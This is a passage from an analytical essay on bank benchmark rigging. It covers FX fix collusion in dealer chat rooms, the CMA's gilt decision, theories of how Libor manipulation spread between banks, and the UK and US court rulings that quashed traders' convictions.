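Five minutes later, one of the Bank W dealers warned the HSBC dealer that a firm outside their circle was building an order to buy pounds. The Bank W dealer then sold that firm £186 million himself, so it no longer needed to buy those pounds during the window, when its buying would have pushed the rate up. He told the HSBC dealer that this should have got rid of the "main buyer for u". The sale was only partly a favour, because he had pounds to sell anyway, but he still made a point of mentioning how much he had paid in brokers' fees.

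At 3:54 a third dealer at Bank W asked the HSBC dealer to tell him when he had only ten million left to sell. Less than a minute later, the HSBC dealer said he had reached that point. He had therefore sold nearly all of his order at the earlier, higher prices, more than four minutes before the window opened. He said afterwards that he had also oversold by 100 million.

In the published extracts, the HSBC dealer gives this news to only one of his partners. The rest may have believed that he still had 300 or 400 million to sell alongside them. He may have saved the extra 100 million for the window and so helped the others push the rate down. Either way, they congratulated him in several chat rooms just after four. His only regret was that they had not got the rate below a round number.

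### Promises before the window

A dealer who sells early locks in a good price and leaves his partners to push the rate down. A Citibank dealer and a JPMorgan dealer discussed this temptation openly before a euro fix. One had €300 million to sell, and the other, who had much more, gave him another €500 million so that they would have €800 million each. This resembled the yen trader's facilitation trades because it gave both men the same stake in a lower rate. The dealer who gave away the €500 million then said that they both had to do some of their selling at the fix, and told his partner not to "sell em all and take foot off". "i promise i will," the partner answered, and the other promised too.

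WM/Reuters published a rate but not who had sold what in the window, so a dealer couldn't check such a promise as easily as a trader could check a Libor submission. Dealers could check one another on the rouble rate, which Barclays helped to rig, because the Chicago Mercantile Exchange asked banks for estimates and published each one under the bank's name. Dealers agreed in a chat to lower that rate by a few kopecks, and the Barclays dealer then submitted an artificially low figure that all of them could look up.

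Fourteen seconds after 4 p.m., one of the two euro dealers reported that he was "hosed", and the other replied, "Ditto." They had lost money despite having €1.6 billion to sell between them. Currency trading averaged $5.3 trillion a day in April 2013, or under $4 billion a minute across all currencies if spread evenly over 24 hours. Their combined order was huge, even allowing for how busy the market is at the fix, but somebody else's buying outweighed it.

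In another failed attempt, a dealer asked for help with $130 million that he had to buy with Swiss francs. A member of the room took the other side of the order, saying he had nothing else to do. The group then tried to push the euro with a few small orders. One of them concluded, "wmr is impossible," referring to the WM/Reuters fix.

The CFTC's 2014 selection covers eight attempts to manipulate a fix, and the dealers themselves said these two failed. The true failure rate was probably higher than a quarter, because the CFTC was choosing examples of misconduct and successful attempts make better examples. The dealers' congratulations are also weak evidence of success, since a dealer might have made money on a rate that would have moved his way anyway.

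### What an outsider lost

The benefit of belonging to a chat room was clearest when a member's orders went against the group's. The FCA's notice to UBS describes one such day, involving a different benchmark, the European Central Bank's 1:15 p.m. fix, which captured the rate at a single moment.

The UBS dealer wanted the euro to fall. Dealers at two other firms, A and B, were also selling, but a dealer at Firm C told the chat room he had €65 million to buy. Firms A and B traded with him before the fix, which left him with only €10 million still to buy, and Firm B's dealer advised him to "go late", when the rate would be lower.

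An outsider would have had no such warning. In the sterling example above, a dealer with £65 million to buy for clients might have bought steadily as the rate fell, at an average of $1.6010, and then had to hand over the pounds at $1.6000, losing $65,000. A member who knew to wait could have bought at the bottom and lost nothing.

The UBS dealer had told the room that he had €200 million to sell, and later €250 million. The FCA counted only €86 million in orders from his clients. He built this up to €211 million by trading with others in the market, so he may have been telling the room what he planned to sell. One second before the fix, he placed an order to sell €100 million at 1.3092, below the best bid. That order made up 29% of the euros sold for dollars on that platform over about seven seconds. The fix was 1.3092, and UBS made $513,000.

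Nobody has measured how much a dealer lost over a year by being excluded. The information was useful on ordinary days too, since members could use it to judge which way the fix was likely to go. But it did not always make them money. One UBS dealer found it funny that a colleague's bad day coincided with "his mates" at other firms "having horrors too". Someone like the HSBC dealer, who was active in at least seven chat rooms, could have lost his place in one and still known most of what was going on, so the threat of exclusion must have mattered more to a dealer who had only one room.

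### The government bond chats

Traders in British government bonds, known as gilts, did similar things in the same years, but the CMA did not issue its decision until 21 February 2025. It found that five pairs of banks had broken competition law by exchanging sensitive information in one-to-one chats. Deutsche Bank paid no fine because it had reported the conduct. The other four banks agreed to pay £104.46 million in total: Royal Bank of Canada £34.2 million, Morgan Stanley £29.7 million, HSBC £23.4 million and Citi £17.16 million.

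| Pair of banks | Dates with unlawful exchanges | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Deutsche Bank and Royal Bank of Canada | 41 | November 2009 to April 2013 |
| Deutsche Bank and HSBC | 12 | October 2009 to June 2010 |
| Citi and Deutsche Bank | 12 | July 2012 to January 2013 |
| Deutsche Bank and Morgan Stanley | 8 | October 2009 to June 2011 |
| Citi and Morgan Stanley | 3 | December 2011 to February 2012 |

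One Deutsche Bank trader took part in four of the five pairings. Unlike the currency dealers, the traders in these chats had no daily benchmark to manipulate together. They were competing to buy and sell the same bonds, and they mostly exchanged the "mid", the midpoint price each used to work out what to charge.

The Deutsche Bank trader told investigators that comparing mids was "a form of sanity check". In *UK government bonds* (2025), its decision on Deutsche Bank and Royal Bank of Canada, the CMA accepted that the traders wanted reassurance but treated this as part of the harm. Gilts had no single market price, and a trader unsure of his own figure might quote a bad price or decline to quote. A rival's mid reduced that uncertainty for him but not for his other competitors or his clients. The CMA ruled that the exchanges were anti-competitive by their nature, and made no finding on whether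 they had affected prices.

On a few days the two traders went further and held back from trades at each other's request. In March 2010 the Royal Bank of Canada trader asked the Deutsche Bank trader to withdraw a price for a while, and he did. That April, the Deutsche Bank trader asked his rival not to accept a price he was showing, because he was "tempting someone in", and his rival agreed.

A week later the two traders were competing for the same deal, an exchange of one gilt for another. The Deutsche Bank trader was trying to get a customer to deal at 43 and found the Royal Bank of Canada trader offering 42.75. His rival told him to "get off my lawn". The Deutsche Bank trader suggested that they stop fighting and both "build the brick wall at 43", and his rival agreed. Two hours later the Deutsche Bank trader complained that his rival was "killing me at 42.1". The Royal Bank of Canada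 trader said the price was wrong and apologised for undercutting him.

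## How did the practice spread from one bank to the next?

Eighteen banks regularly submitted figures for dollar Libor around the time of the financial crisis. At least 14 of them later paid fines or settlements over Libor, by Stenfors and Muchimba's count. At least 14 of the 18 paid over the currency markets, so at least ten paid over both.

So many banks were involved that the practice seems to have spread from one to the next. Traders who changed employers or brokers who served several banks may have carried it. Newcomers may have learned it as one of the rules of the market, or absorbed it from a culture that bankers shared across firms. But the banks may instead have given in to the same temptation independently.

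The count can't show which of these happened. All 18 banks answered the same question every morning and went through the same crisis, so there would be offenders at nearly all of them with or without copying. The count gives no dates, so it can't show who began. It also mixes fines with private settlements. The *Memorandum of Law in Support of OTC Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion* (2025), a court filing, lists ten of the 18 among the banks that settled with one group of investors, who accused them of keeping dollar Libor artificially low. A bank can settle without admitting wrongdoing, and in September 2025 a judge dismissed the investors' remaining claims for lack of evidence.

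A payment over Libor doesn't show that a bank's dollar desk did anything wrong, either. At UBS, the FSA found at least 800 documented requests from traders about yen Libor and 90 about sterling, but only two about the dollar, and apparently nobody acted on those two. Even so, the dollar desk may not have behaved better than the others. Until October 2008, the desk that made UBS's dollar submissions also traded interest rate swaps, so its traders could set the figure themselves without sending a request. According to an email from December 2005, a senior manager wanted to keep that arrangement because the desk's swaps were so exposed to the rate.

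### Low dollar figures in the crisis

The understating of dollar Libor between 2007 and 2009 is the best test of whether a common incentive was enough to spread the practice. Lending between banks nearly stopped in that period, and journalists began to read the daily submissions as a sign of which banks were in trouble.

At UBS, the practice began on 9 August 2007, after Bloomberg reported that the bank's overnight dollar figure was 65 basis points higher than the day before. UBS looked into the figure and concluded that it was an error. That day a manager advised colleagues to "err on the low side" for the time being, "to protect our franchise in these sensitive markets". Profits on the bank's trading positions would be a "secondary priority for now".

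By April 2008 UBS's own staff were remarking on the gap between its Libor submissions and what it paid to borrow. On 9 April the bank submitted 2.71% for three-month dollars, although it was paying 2.81% on commercial paper, a form of short-term borrowing from investors. When one manager asked why the bank didn't submit 2.81%, another agreed that it should. The first replied that the bank's treasury department would be furious with the submitters "for being the highest bank in the poll".

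On 16 April the *Wall Street Journal* reported suspicions that banks were understating their borrowing costs. The next day UBS and several other banks raised their dollar figures. UBS's submitters now had instructions to stay in the "middle of the pack". A common incentive would produce this pattern, because the article reached every bank on the same morning and each could see for itself that looking too low had become risky as well.

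Barclays had the same worry. In *The Libor Scandal*, Thompson quotes messages from the FSA's 2012 notice on the bank. In one, the sender asks for yen figures closer to those of other banks, warning that otherwise "the rumours will start flying about Barclays needing money". In another, an employee says the bank is submitting 4.98% "only because of the reputational risk".

Barclays may also have felt pressure from officials. A few weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, Paul Tucker, a senior official at the Bank of England, called Bob Diamond, who later became Barclays' chief executive. By Diamond's account, Tucker said that senior people in government had noticed how high Barclays' submissions were, and that the submissions did not always need to be so high. Diamond discussed the call with a colleague, Jerry del Missier, who took it as an instruction to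 lower them. Tucker strongly denied giving one. If del Missier's reading explains some of Barclays' low figures, the immediate cause of those figures was a perceived official instruction rather than a rival's example or the bank's own fear of looking weak.

A bank could also understate its rate without partners. Traders needed help from other banks because their contracts paid out on the published average, but a bank worried about its reputation cared about the figure printed next to its own name. If anything, it would look stronger if its rivals' figures stayed high.

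The reputational motive sometimes cost the traders money. In October 2008, UBS stood to lose $4 million for each basis point that yen Libor rose. A manager complained that the "middle of the pack" instruction had just helped raise the rate by half a basis point, which would have cost the bank about $2 million. He asked for an exception for the yen and got a small one. The two kinds of misreporting could therefore move the same bank's figures in opposite directions, so an explanation of one may not fit the other.

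### Following the crowd

Banks shared an incentive, but they also watched each other. In June 2008 UBS tried to move its dollar submissions closer to what it was paying to borrow. It had just attended its first meeting of the committee that ran Libor, where members discussed the gap between the two. On 4 June a manager wrote that UBS seemed to be "the only bank trying to move in that direction". By 17 June UBS had given up and returned to the middle of the range of submissions. One submitter pointed out that a bank could get bad press even there, "because the crowd is too low".

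UBS was now submitting low figures because other banks did, which is a form of contagion. No one at a rival bank had to ask UBS to do this, since it could read the other banks' published figures each day.

As a simplified example, suppose three banks' actual borrowing rates are 2.80%, 2.90% and 3.00%, the published rate is the simple average of the rates they submit, and no bank will submit a rate above the previous day's average.

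| Day | Strongest bank | Middle bank | Weakest bank | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.80% | 2.90% | 3.00% | 2.90% |
| 2 | 2.80% | 2.90% | 2.90% | 2.87% |
| 3 | 2.80% | 2.87% | 2.87% | 2.84% |
| 4 | 2.80% | 2.84% | 2.84% | 2.83% |
| Eventually | 2.80% | 2.80% | 2.80% | 2.80% |

On the second day only the weakest bank is lying. That lowers the average, which makes the middle bank's figure look too high, so it starts lying as well. In the end all three submit the strongest bank's honest figure, though they never agreed to do so and none of them was trying to move the rate.

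Investors who sued the panel banks in New York argued that 16 banks had agreed to hold dollar Libor down, partly so that one bank's troubles would not frighten the market about the rest. In September 2025 Judge Naomi Reice Buchwald ruled against them, calling such a conspiracy "economically senseless", according to Davis Polk's *Complete victory in 15-year LIBOR antitrust litigation*, an account by one of the banks' law firms. The banks had handed over nearly 3.8 million documents, and the investors' lawyers had questioned 62 witnesses. The judge found no direct evidence of a conspiracy, according to Paul, Weiss' *Deutsche Bank Wins Summary Judgment in USD LIBOR MDL*, also by lawyers for the winning side.

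She also held that the investors hadn't shown that dollar Libor was lower than it would otherwise have been. Their experts had not separated the effect of a conspiracy from that of the crisis, and the messages about low submissions were too infrequent to prove that the rate was too low throughout. The UBS messages are consistent with this ruling because they show only that one bank shaded its figures at certain times.

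The investors have appealed, and the American Antitrust Institute (2026), a non-profit that supports them, argues that a jury should have heard the case. It points to 367 documented instances in which panel banks apparently told brokers what they planned to submit. It also cites a Bank of America submitter who said she was aware of "a market consensus around the setting of LIBOR".

Under American law, competitors who behave alike have not necessarily conspired. Proving a conspiracy requires further evidence that makes an agreement more likely than independent decisions, and the judge thought these statements left both possibilities open. The ruling therefore doesn't prove that each bank acted alone. But a submitter at the middle bank in the example, who had only read the table every morning, might also describe what was going on as "market consensus".

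### Rules that the banks wrote

The traders' requests are harder to explain by incentives alone, because a trader had to know that favours were available and whom to ask.

Stenfors and Muchimba think that traders learned this as a convention, much as children learn a playground game. They also compare Libor to the economist John Maynard Keynes's beauty contest, in which newspaper readers win a prize for choosing the faces that most other readers choose. A sensible entrant ignores his own taste and guesses what the others will pick. Stenfors and Muchimba argue that submitters likewise had to guess one another's figures, and that deception became "part of the game".

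The banks and their trade association had also written the rules for Libor. The only penalty was expulsion from the panel, which the association never imposed over the scandal. According to the FSA's notice on UBS, a committee of panel banks had sole responsibility for how Libor worked. UBS had no policy on how to make submissions until August 2008, and it gave its submitters no formal training. New submitters therefore had to learn the job from whoever was already doing it.

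Some of the manipulation became so routine that nobody had to request it. For example, UBS rounded all its Swiss franc submissions by a quarter to half a basis point in whichever direction suited its trading position.

The beauty contest comparison fits the crisis submissions well, because UBS was trying to keep its rates close to what it expected the other banks to submit. It describes the traders' requests poorly, since the traders asked for rates that suited their own positions, whatever other banks were submitting. The playground comparison fits those requests better, but it explains only how a newcomer picks up a practice that is already under way, and not how the practice reached a bank where nobody was doing it.

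In *Bank scandals suggest cultural problems are industry-wide*, McConnell suggests that Libor rigging may have come from a "macro-culture" that financial professionals share across firms. The currency dealers who protected one another against their own banks' branches would be a good example. But the main evidence for such a culture is the misconduct it is supposed to explain.

Conduct at UBS also varied a good deal from desk to desk, which a shared culture would not lead one to expect. Traders in several currencies asked the bank's own submitters for favourable figures. Four traders, all dealing in yen Libor, used brokers to influence other banks. Only one colluded with other banks directly. One bank's documents are thin evidence, but they suggest that asking one's own submitter was tempting and obvious enough for many people to think of it independently, while approaching a rival depended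 much more on the individual trader.

### People who changed jobs

Some of those people had worked for more than one panel bank. Tom Hayes had traded at both UBS and Citigroup, according to the Associated Press's *5 traders jailed for rigging key interest rates have their convictions quashed* (2026). In 2025, the UK Supreme Court quashed the convictions of Hayes and one other trader because the judges had misdirected the juries.

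A trader who changed banks could bring the practice with him, but the job change alone doesn't show that he did. Requests at UBS multiplied after the yen trader arrived in 2006, although the practice had begun there before he came. The yen brokers carried requests between banks, but a submitter who copied a broker's false figure without knowing it was false had not adopted the practice.

Better evidence on whether employees carry misconduct between firms comes from American financial advisers. After the industry expelled Stratton Oakmont, an advisory firm with a reputation for fraud, many of its advisers found jobs elsewhere. *Is Fraud Contagious?* (Dimmock, Gerken and Graham, 2015) recounts that their new colleagues soon began to commit similar frauds. The industry's regulator, FINRA, now places extra requirements on firms that employ many people from disciplined firms.

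But the new colleagues may already have been dishonest. Dishonest advisers and firms that tolerate dishonesty may seek each other out. *Misconduct and market implications* (2026) notes that much of the money an adviser manages follows the adviser to a new firm, which gives the firm a reason to overlook a bad record. People in the same office also share a boss and a local market, and either might encourage fraud even if no one copies a colleague.

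Dimmock and his co-authors avoided this problem by studying mergers, in which advisers gain new colleagues they did not choose. In their example, a firm with branches in Atlanta, Boston and Chicago buys another with branches in Boston, Chicago and Detroit, and the Boston and Chicago branches combine. Suppose only the buyer's Boston advisers have a history of fraud. Advisers from the acquired firm's Boston branch now work beside them, while those from its Chicago branch have gained honest colleagues. Both groups came from the same firm and went through the same merger, so if the Boston group later commits more fraud than the Chicago group, the new colleagues are a likely reason.

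The study covered 483 mergers between 1999 and 2011. It counted an adviser as having committed fraud if a customer made a written complaint that was neither withdrawn nor dismissed. These complaints were typically about unsuitable investments, unauthorised trades or trading just to earn commission. Advisers who joined a branch with an above-average rate of past fraud were 38% more likely to commit fraud in the next three years than advisers from the same firm who joined a branch with less past fraud.

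Fraud was rare, so the absolute difference is small. About 1.8% of advisers committed fraud in the three years after a merger. A 38% increase would raise that to about 2.5%, or seven more offenders per thousand advisers. An adviser's own past mattered far more. About 15.2% of those who had committed fraud before the merger did so again, compared with 1.65% of the others.

But one offender can influence many colleagues. McQuater, in *Viral actions*, reports that the figure was 37% in the version published in 2018, and that each case of misconduct led, on average, to another 0.59 cases among co-workers. Good conduct did not seem to spread the same way. Gerken told McQuater that most advisers behave well most of the time, so they learn nothing new from an honest colleague, but meeting a dishonest one makes them reconsider what they could get away with.

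The researchers tested several other explanations. When they reassigned advisers at random to other branches of the merged firm 5,000 times, the effect disappeared on average. The original effect was essentially unchanged when they left out supervisors, so lax or dishonest bosses were not the cause. Weak controls at the buyer's branches did not explain it either, because advisers from the buying firms were affected at least as much as those from the acquired firms. The effect also remained when they compared branches of the same firm in the same county. It seemed somewhat stronger between advisers of similar age or the same ethnicity, although the evidence for that was weaker.

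The design still assumes that firms did not choose their mergers based on branch traits that were also linked to fraud. Complaints also record only the fraud that customers noticed. A branch with a bad history might attract warier customers, which would make its new arrivals look worse than they were.

The study has another limit that matters more for Libor. An adviser can cheat a client without help, and the colleagues in the study worked in the same office for the same firm. The result makes it quite plausible that a trader or submitter picked up the habit from a colleague nearby. It does much less to explain how a trader at one bank came to do favours for a trader at another, who worked for a competitor and might have wanted the opposite rate.

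Parsons, Sulaeman and Titman (2018), in *The Geography of Financial Misconduct*, found that a firm was more likely to engage in misconduct when neighbouring firms did, particularly firms of similar size or with chief executives of similar age. They attribute this to peer influence rather than regional differences in enforcement. But local waves of financial misconduct coincided with waves of political corruption. Misconduct may have spread from business to politics or the other way, or something about the place may have encouraged both.

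### How one defection can tip a firm

If people do influence each other in this way, a small change can have a large effect. *Social and Economic Networks in Corporate Culture* (Easley and O'Hara, 2025) presents a mathematical model of how that might happen. People in the model choose whether to cooperate at work and whether to treat their friends fairly. Workers share part of the firm's revenue equally, so each worker who cooperates makes the full effort but gets only a fraction of the revenue it brings in. If money were all that mattered, nobody would cooperate.

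In the model, people stay honest for psychological reasons. They feel guilty about cheating a friend only if the friend expected fair treatment. Those who treat their friends well also feel uncomfortable about behaving badly at work.

In an example with invented numbers, a firm has ten workers. Cooperating takes effort worth 10 to each worker. It earns them 6 in extra pay if all nine colleagues cooperate too, and 1 less for each colleague who doesn't. Cheating causes discomfort worth 4. While everyone cooperates, a worker who cheated would save 10 in effort but lose 6 in pay and feel 4 in discomfort, so each has just enough reason to keep cooperating. If one person stops, cheating would mean only 5 in lost pay and 4 in discomfort for each of the other nine. That is less than the 10 they would save, so they all stop too.

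Easley and O'Hara call this a "culture cliff". A firm further from the edge can withstand more shocks. If the discomfort were worth 6, the firm in the example would survive two defections and collapse at the third. Rebuilding cooperation is harder, because the first worker to cooperate again makes the full effort and gets very little back.

The first defector might be someone whose friends outside work have begun to cheat one another. That person stops expecting fair treatment, starts cheating friends in return, and no longer feels uncomfortable cheating at work. Since friends often work for different firms, bad conduct can spread between firms even if nobody changes jobs.

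Easley and O'Hara's model fits the banks imperfectly because bad behaviour in it harms the firm. Their opening example is a Citigroup executive suspended for allegedly stealing sandwiches from the canteen. Rigging Libor made money for the traders' banks, and it required unusual loyalty to people at rival banks. But the same reasoning applies to any practice that becomes harder to refuse as more people join in, and a submitter whose colleagues all take requests has more to lose by refusing. The model shows that one person could tip a firm into bad behaviour, but not that any of the Libor banks was close enough to that tipping point.

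### Evidence that could decide it

To separate these explanations, a researcher would need the date of each desk's first request and the work history of everyone there. If carriers spread the practice, requests should begin at a bank soon after it hired someone from a desk where they were routine, and similar desks that made no such hire should go longer without requests. If newcomers learned a convention, people who had never worked on a desk where requests were routine should start making them soon after joining one where others already did. If the incentive was enough, requests should rise and fall with the size of the desk's positions, whoever worked there, and should appear at banks that had no contact with one another.

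It would also help to look at what happened after traders left. When the yen trader left UBS, his junior colleague kept using the brokers for about four months, so the practice outlasted the person most responsible for it. But the colleague had also inherited the trader's positions, which gave him the same reason to want a particular rate.

Comparing each bank's dollar submissions with what it actually paid to borrow, day by day, could help show how the understatement spread. If banks were responding separately to bad news, their figures should have fallen when the news came out, whereas if they were following each other, their figures should have moved only after their rivals' had appeared.

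The regulators' notices can't support a study of this kind. They mostly identify other banks and traders by letters or numbers, which makes it hard to follow anyone from one employer to the next. And because regulators wrote the notices to justify penalties, they contain little about desks where nobody made requests.

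## Was it clearly wrong at the time?

A practice is a misconduct norm only if people in the group know it is forbidden. If traders honestly believed they could ask for a favourable Libor figure, then they were spreading an ordinary business habit that the authorities condemned afterwards. The British criminal cases did not settle whether traders believed this. Juries convicted seven traders and submitters of conspiracy to defraud between 2015 and 2019, but by October 2026 the courts had quashed all seven convictions because the trial judges had given the juries the wrong instructions. No court found that the defendants were innocent or that the rules allowed what they did.

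### The trial of Tom Hayes

Tom Hayes traded yen derivatives in Tokyo, first for UBS and then for Citigroup. The regulators' notices don't name the UBS yen trader, but Hayes's job and dates match. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which prosecutes complex fraud in Britain, charged him with eight counts of conspiracy to defraud. In August 2015, after a 47-day trial, a jury convicted him on all eight. The judge sentenced him to 14 years in prison, which the Court of Appeal reduced to 11.

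Parliament did not create a specific offence of making misleading statements about a benchmark until 2012. The SFO therefore relied on conspiracy to defraud, an old offence that judges had developed. It requires an agreement between at least two people, dishonest means, and an intention to harm someone, usually financially. As Leggatt notes, the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, had called the offence an "indefensible anomaly" and wanted to abolish it.

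According to the SFO, the dishonest means were "false or misleading" submissions. But a submission is just a number, so it can be false only in what the submitter implies about it. According to Leggatt, each submitter implied that the number was their opinion of what the bank would pay to borrow. If the submitter did not hold that opinion, the submission was a lie.

Hayes admitted asking for figures that suited his trades. In his defence, he said that on any morning a bank could borrow at a range of rates, perhaps from 1.21% to 1.25%, and that all of them were valid answers. If a submitter was hesitating between 1.23% and 1.24%, Hayes wanted the submitter to pick the one that helped Hayes's trades. He agreed that asking for 4% would have been wrong.

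The judge's instructions kept the jury from considering this defence. He told them that, as a matter of law, a figure could not be a genuine assessment if the submitter had taken the bank's trading into account at all, even if the submitter would have sent the same figure anyway. Nobody disputed that Hayes had asked for favourable figures, so the jury only had to decide whether he had been dishonest.

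### What the Supreme Court decided

In July 2025 the UK Supreme Court unanimously quashed Hayes's convictions and that of Carlo Palombo, a former Barclays trader whom a jury had convicted over Euribor by ten votes to two. Leggatt wrote that whether a submission was genuine depended on what the submitter believed, which is a question of fact for a jury. Jurors might well infer from a trader's request that the figure was not the submitter's real opinion, but the judge was wrong to tell them they had to.

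The Court of Appeal had upheld the convictions in 2024, partly on the ground that there was only one right answer. It reasoned that a bank offered loans at between 2.50% and 2.53% would take the one at 2.50%, so it should submit that rate. Leggatt replied that submitters usually had no offers and were estimating. He said that someone who thinks a loan would cost between 2.50% and 2.53% has no reason to report the lowest figure, and that doing so would be "irrational optimism".

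Leggatt was much less sympathetic to the traders on what the rules allowed. He thought it "unimpeachable" that the Libor definition left no room for a bank's commercial advantage. He illustrated the point for Euribor with a teacher who believes that an essay deserves anything from 75 to 80 out of 100, and awards 80 because the parents have promised money for a high mark. The teacher may sincerely consider 80 a fair mark, but nobody would accept the arrangement. Similarly, a submission could break the benchmark's rules without being false.

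He also wrote that in each case there was "ample evidence" on which a properly directed jury could have convicted. Much of the evidence against Hayes came from his own interviews with the SFO in 2013. He gave them under an agreement to cooperate and plead guilty, which he made while facing possible extradition to the United States and later withdrew from. A new jury would have had to decide how far the prospect of extradition had shaped his answers. The SFO has decided against retrials because the men have already served their sentences, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's summary, *Supreme Court overturns LIBOR convictions* (2025).

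### One request under three tests

In January 2022, an American appeals court had already reversed two Libor convictions for a different reason. The defendants, Matthew Connolly and Gavin Black, had worked for Deutsche Bank. Connolly was the supervisor whose request in November 2005 led the bank's submitter to send 4.295% instead of 4.29%.

At their trial, the prosecutor told the jury that a bank borrows at the lowest rate and "there's no range". The appeal court held instead that a submission was true if the bank could have requested, received and accepted a loan at that rate, whatever its reason for choosing the figure. The prosecutors had not shown that Deutsche Bank couldn't have borrowed at the rates it submitted, so the court acquitted both men.

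Leggatt thought hardly any submission would fail this test. A bank can always borrow at more than the market rate, so an inflated figure could never be false. A low figure would be almost impossible to prove false on a morning when nobody was lending.

| Court | What makes a submission false | Connolly's 4.295% |
|---|---|---|
| Hayes's trial judge, 2015 | The submitter considered the bank's trading | False |
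| US appeal court, 2022 | The bank could not have borrowed at that rate | Not false |
| UK Supreme Court, 2025 | The submitter did not believe the figure | For a jury to decide |

Before Connolly's request, the submitter thought the figure was "looking like 29", meaning 4.29%. A British jury could take that as the submitter's real opinion and the extra half basis point as a lie. It could also conclude that nobody has an opinion that precise and both figures seemed equally good to him.

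Hayes might never have reached the Supreme Court without the American ruling in Connolly and Black, although the court didn't adopt the American test. The Court of Appeal had rejected the argument about the jury instructions in five decisions. In December 2021, the Criminal Cases Review Commission, an independent body that can send convictions back to the appeal courts, had provisionally decided not to refer Hayes's case. After the American ruling, the commission referred it, and the American authorities dropped their charges against him.

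In 2018, a New York jury acquitted the three currency dealers of a different charge, conspiring to fix prices. That charge depended on whether competitors had made an agreement, not on whether anyone had misstated an opinion. Juries don't give reasons, so the jurors may have seen the dealers' chats as normal business or found the proof of an agreement too weak.

### Which convictions remain

On 7 October 2026 the Court of Appeal quashed five more convictions. The Criminal Cases Review Commission wrote in *Court of Appeal praises CCRC as five city traders’ convictions are quashed* (2026) that it had found nothing to distinguish these cases from those of Hayes and Palombo. The Associated Press reported that the SFO did not oppose the appeals. Two days later the court quashed an eighth conviction, which apparently left only one of the nine convictions the SFO had obtained.

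| Defendant | Benchmark | Basis of conviction | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Hayes | Yen Libor | Jury, 2015 | Quashed, July 2025 |
| Jay Merchant, Jonathan Mathew, Alex Pabon | Dollar Libor | Jury, 2016 | Quashed, October 2026 |
| Philippe Moryoussef | Euribor | Jury, 2018 | Quashed, October 2026 |
| Carlo Palombo | Euribor | Jury, 2019 | Quashed, July 2025 |
| Colin Bermingham | Euribor | Jury, 2019 | Quashed, October 2026 |
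| Christian Bittar | Euribor | Guilty plea, 2018 | Quashed, October 2026 |
| Peter Johnson | Dollar Libor | Guilty plea | Apparently still stands |

The eighth was that of Christian Bittar, formerly of Deutsche Bank. Before his trial, Bittar argued that the Euribor rules allowed banks to consider their commercial interests. He pleaded guilty after losing that argument and an appeal. According to Mishcon de Reya, the SFO still considered his conviction and Johnson's safe in December 2025. Bittar told the Court of Appeal that he had pleaded guilty on the wrong legal basis. Harris-Davison (2026), in *Former City trader's rate rigging conviction overturned*, reported that the court quashed the conviction and would give its reasons later. Whatever those reasons are, his plea is weak evidence of what he believed when he was trading, because he entered it after judges had ruled out his main defence.

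Juries also acquitted 11 of the 20 people whom the SFO prosecuted. Six of the 11 were brokers accused of conspiring with Hayes.

None of these rulings affects the regulators' findings against the banks and brokers, the settlements, or the guilty pleas that five banks entered in 2015. Four of those banks pleaded guilty over the currency markets and UBS over Libor. A regulator can fine a firm for breaking the regulator's rules without convincing a jury that anyone lied. Leggatt's view that the Libor definition ruled out considering commercial advantage supports what the regulators said about the rules.

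### Who faced trial

In *The Differential Management of Financial Illegalisms*, the sociologist Angeletti examined who was held responsible for the Libor scandal and how. He observed Hayes's trial and read the full transcripts of that trial and the first American one. He found that by 2019 British and American prosecutors had charged 38 traders, brokers and submitters with manipulating Libor or Euribor, and that eight had pleaded guilty. Two of the eight were Bittar and Johnson, so the other six pleas were presumably American. The ruling in Connolly and Black did not itself undo those six pleas, but it gave the defendants an argument rather like Bittar's.

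Nobody had stood trial for lowballing, which the authorities dealt with through settlements. Thirteen financial institutions paid penalties over the two kinds of manipulation. A settlement spares a bank a public trial and often requires it to hand over evidence against its own employees. Angeletti argues that the settlements put the blame on mid-level employees, understated top managers' role, and helped protect the legitimacy of the financial system.

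Weaker evidence doesn't seem to explain the difference. In April 2008, UBS submitted a dollar rate below what it was paying on its commercial paper, and two of its managers agreed that the figure should have been higher. This doesn't prove that UBS lied, because commercial paper isn't a loan from another bank, but it is at least as strong a sign of lying as a trader's request for a figure at the high end of a range.

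There may have been a legal reason, though. Conspiracy to defraud requires intent to harm someone. A trader who gains on a swap knows that the other side loses the same amount. But a bank that understates its borrowing costs to protect its reputation may have no particular loser in mind. Angeletti worked from public records and couldn't see how prosecutors chose their cases, so his evidence for the pattern is stronger than his evidence for its cause.

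British prosecutors can now charge the banks themselves. Since September 2025, a large organisation commits a crime if someone working for it commits fraud for its benefit and the organisation has no reasonable procedures to prevent it. Dalling and Kell (2025), in *UK Supreme Court Decision in R v Hayes/Palombo*, think this makes companies more likely to be prosecuted in similar cases. Prosecutors would still have to prove the underlying fraud, so they would face the same dispute over what the submitter believed.

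### Accepted practice or known wrongdoing?

At his trial, Hayes said his attempts to influence Libor were common knowledge at the banks he worked for. The prosecutor called it "a myth" that everybody was doing it.

Hayes's account implies that traders followed an accepted practice, which the authorities later redefined as a crime. Some of the people who created Euribor gave evidence that supports this. Nikolaus Bömcke, the main author of its code, said that if two rates were equally appropriate, a bank could submit whichever suited its commercial interests. He and his colleagues had expected the views of 64 banks to balance out. In an August 2010 email quoted by Angeletti, Hayes told his manager at Citigroup that the bank had had no internal rule on the subject until that week. At UBS, traders made requests in chats that dozens of people could read, and a manager had called one of these requests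 a "standing order".

Hayes wrote his email after hours of questioning by lawyers, when he had a strong reason to present the practice as normal. Bömcke was describing Euribor, and was referring only to choices between rates that the submitter thought equally good. A UBS submitter called one figure unbiased, then sent a lower one at traders' request. Also at traders' request, a broker forecast a much steeper fall in Libor than one submitter thought realistic. Those requests are hard to defend even by the standard Hayes proposed. Fraud was also a crime long before 2012, even if nobody had applied fraud law to benchmarks.

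The traders may instead have known they were doing wrong. They paid brokers through trades that had no other purpose, and some currency dealers used code words to avoid detection by compliance staff. Secrecy can have innocent commercial reasons, but these don't explain why the UBS yen trader planned to stagger three banks' cuts to their Libor submissions so that the cuts would look less suspicious. He evidently expected someone to object if they noticed.

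The jury in 2015 had to decide whether honest people would consider Hayes's conduct dishonest and whether he must have realised this. It answered yes to both. The verdict is not strong support for the second view, because the judge had repeatedly told the jurors that the rules required an "honest assessment" and that any thought of trading advantage ruled one out. The jurors may have believed that the judge had already settled whether the conduct was dishonest.

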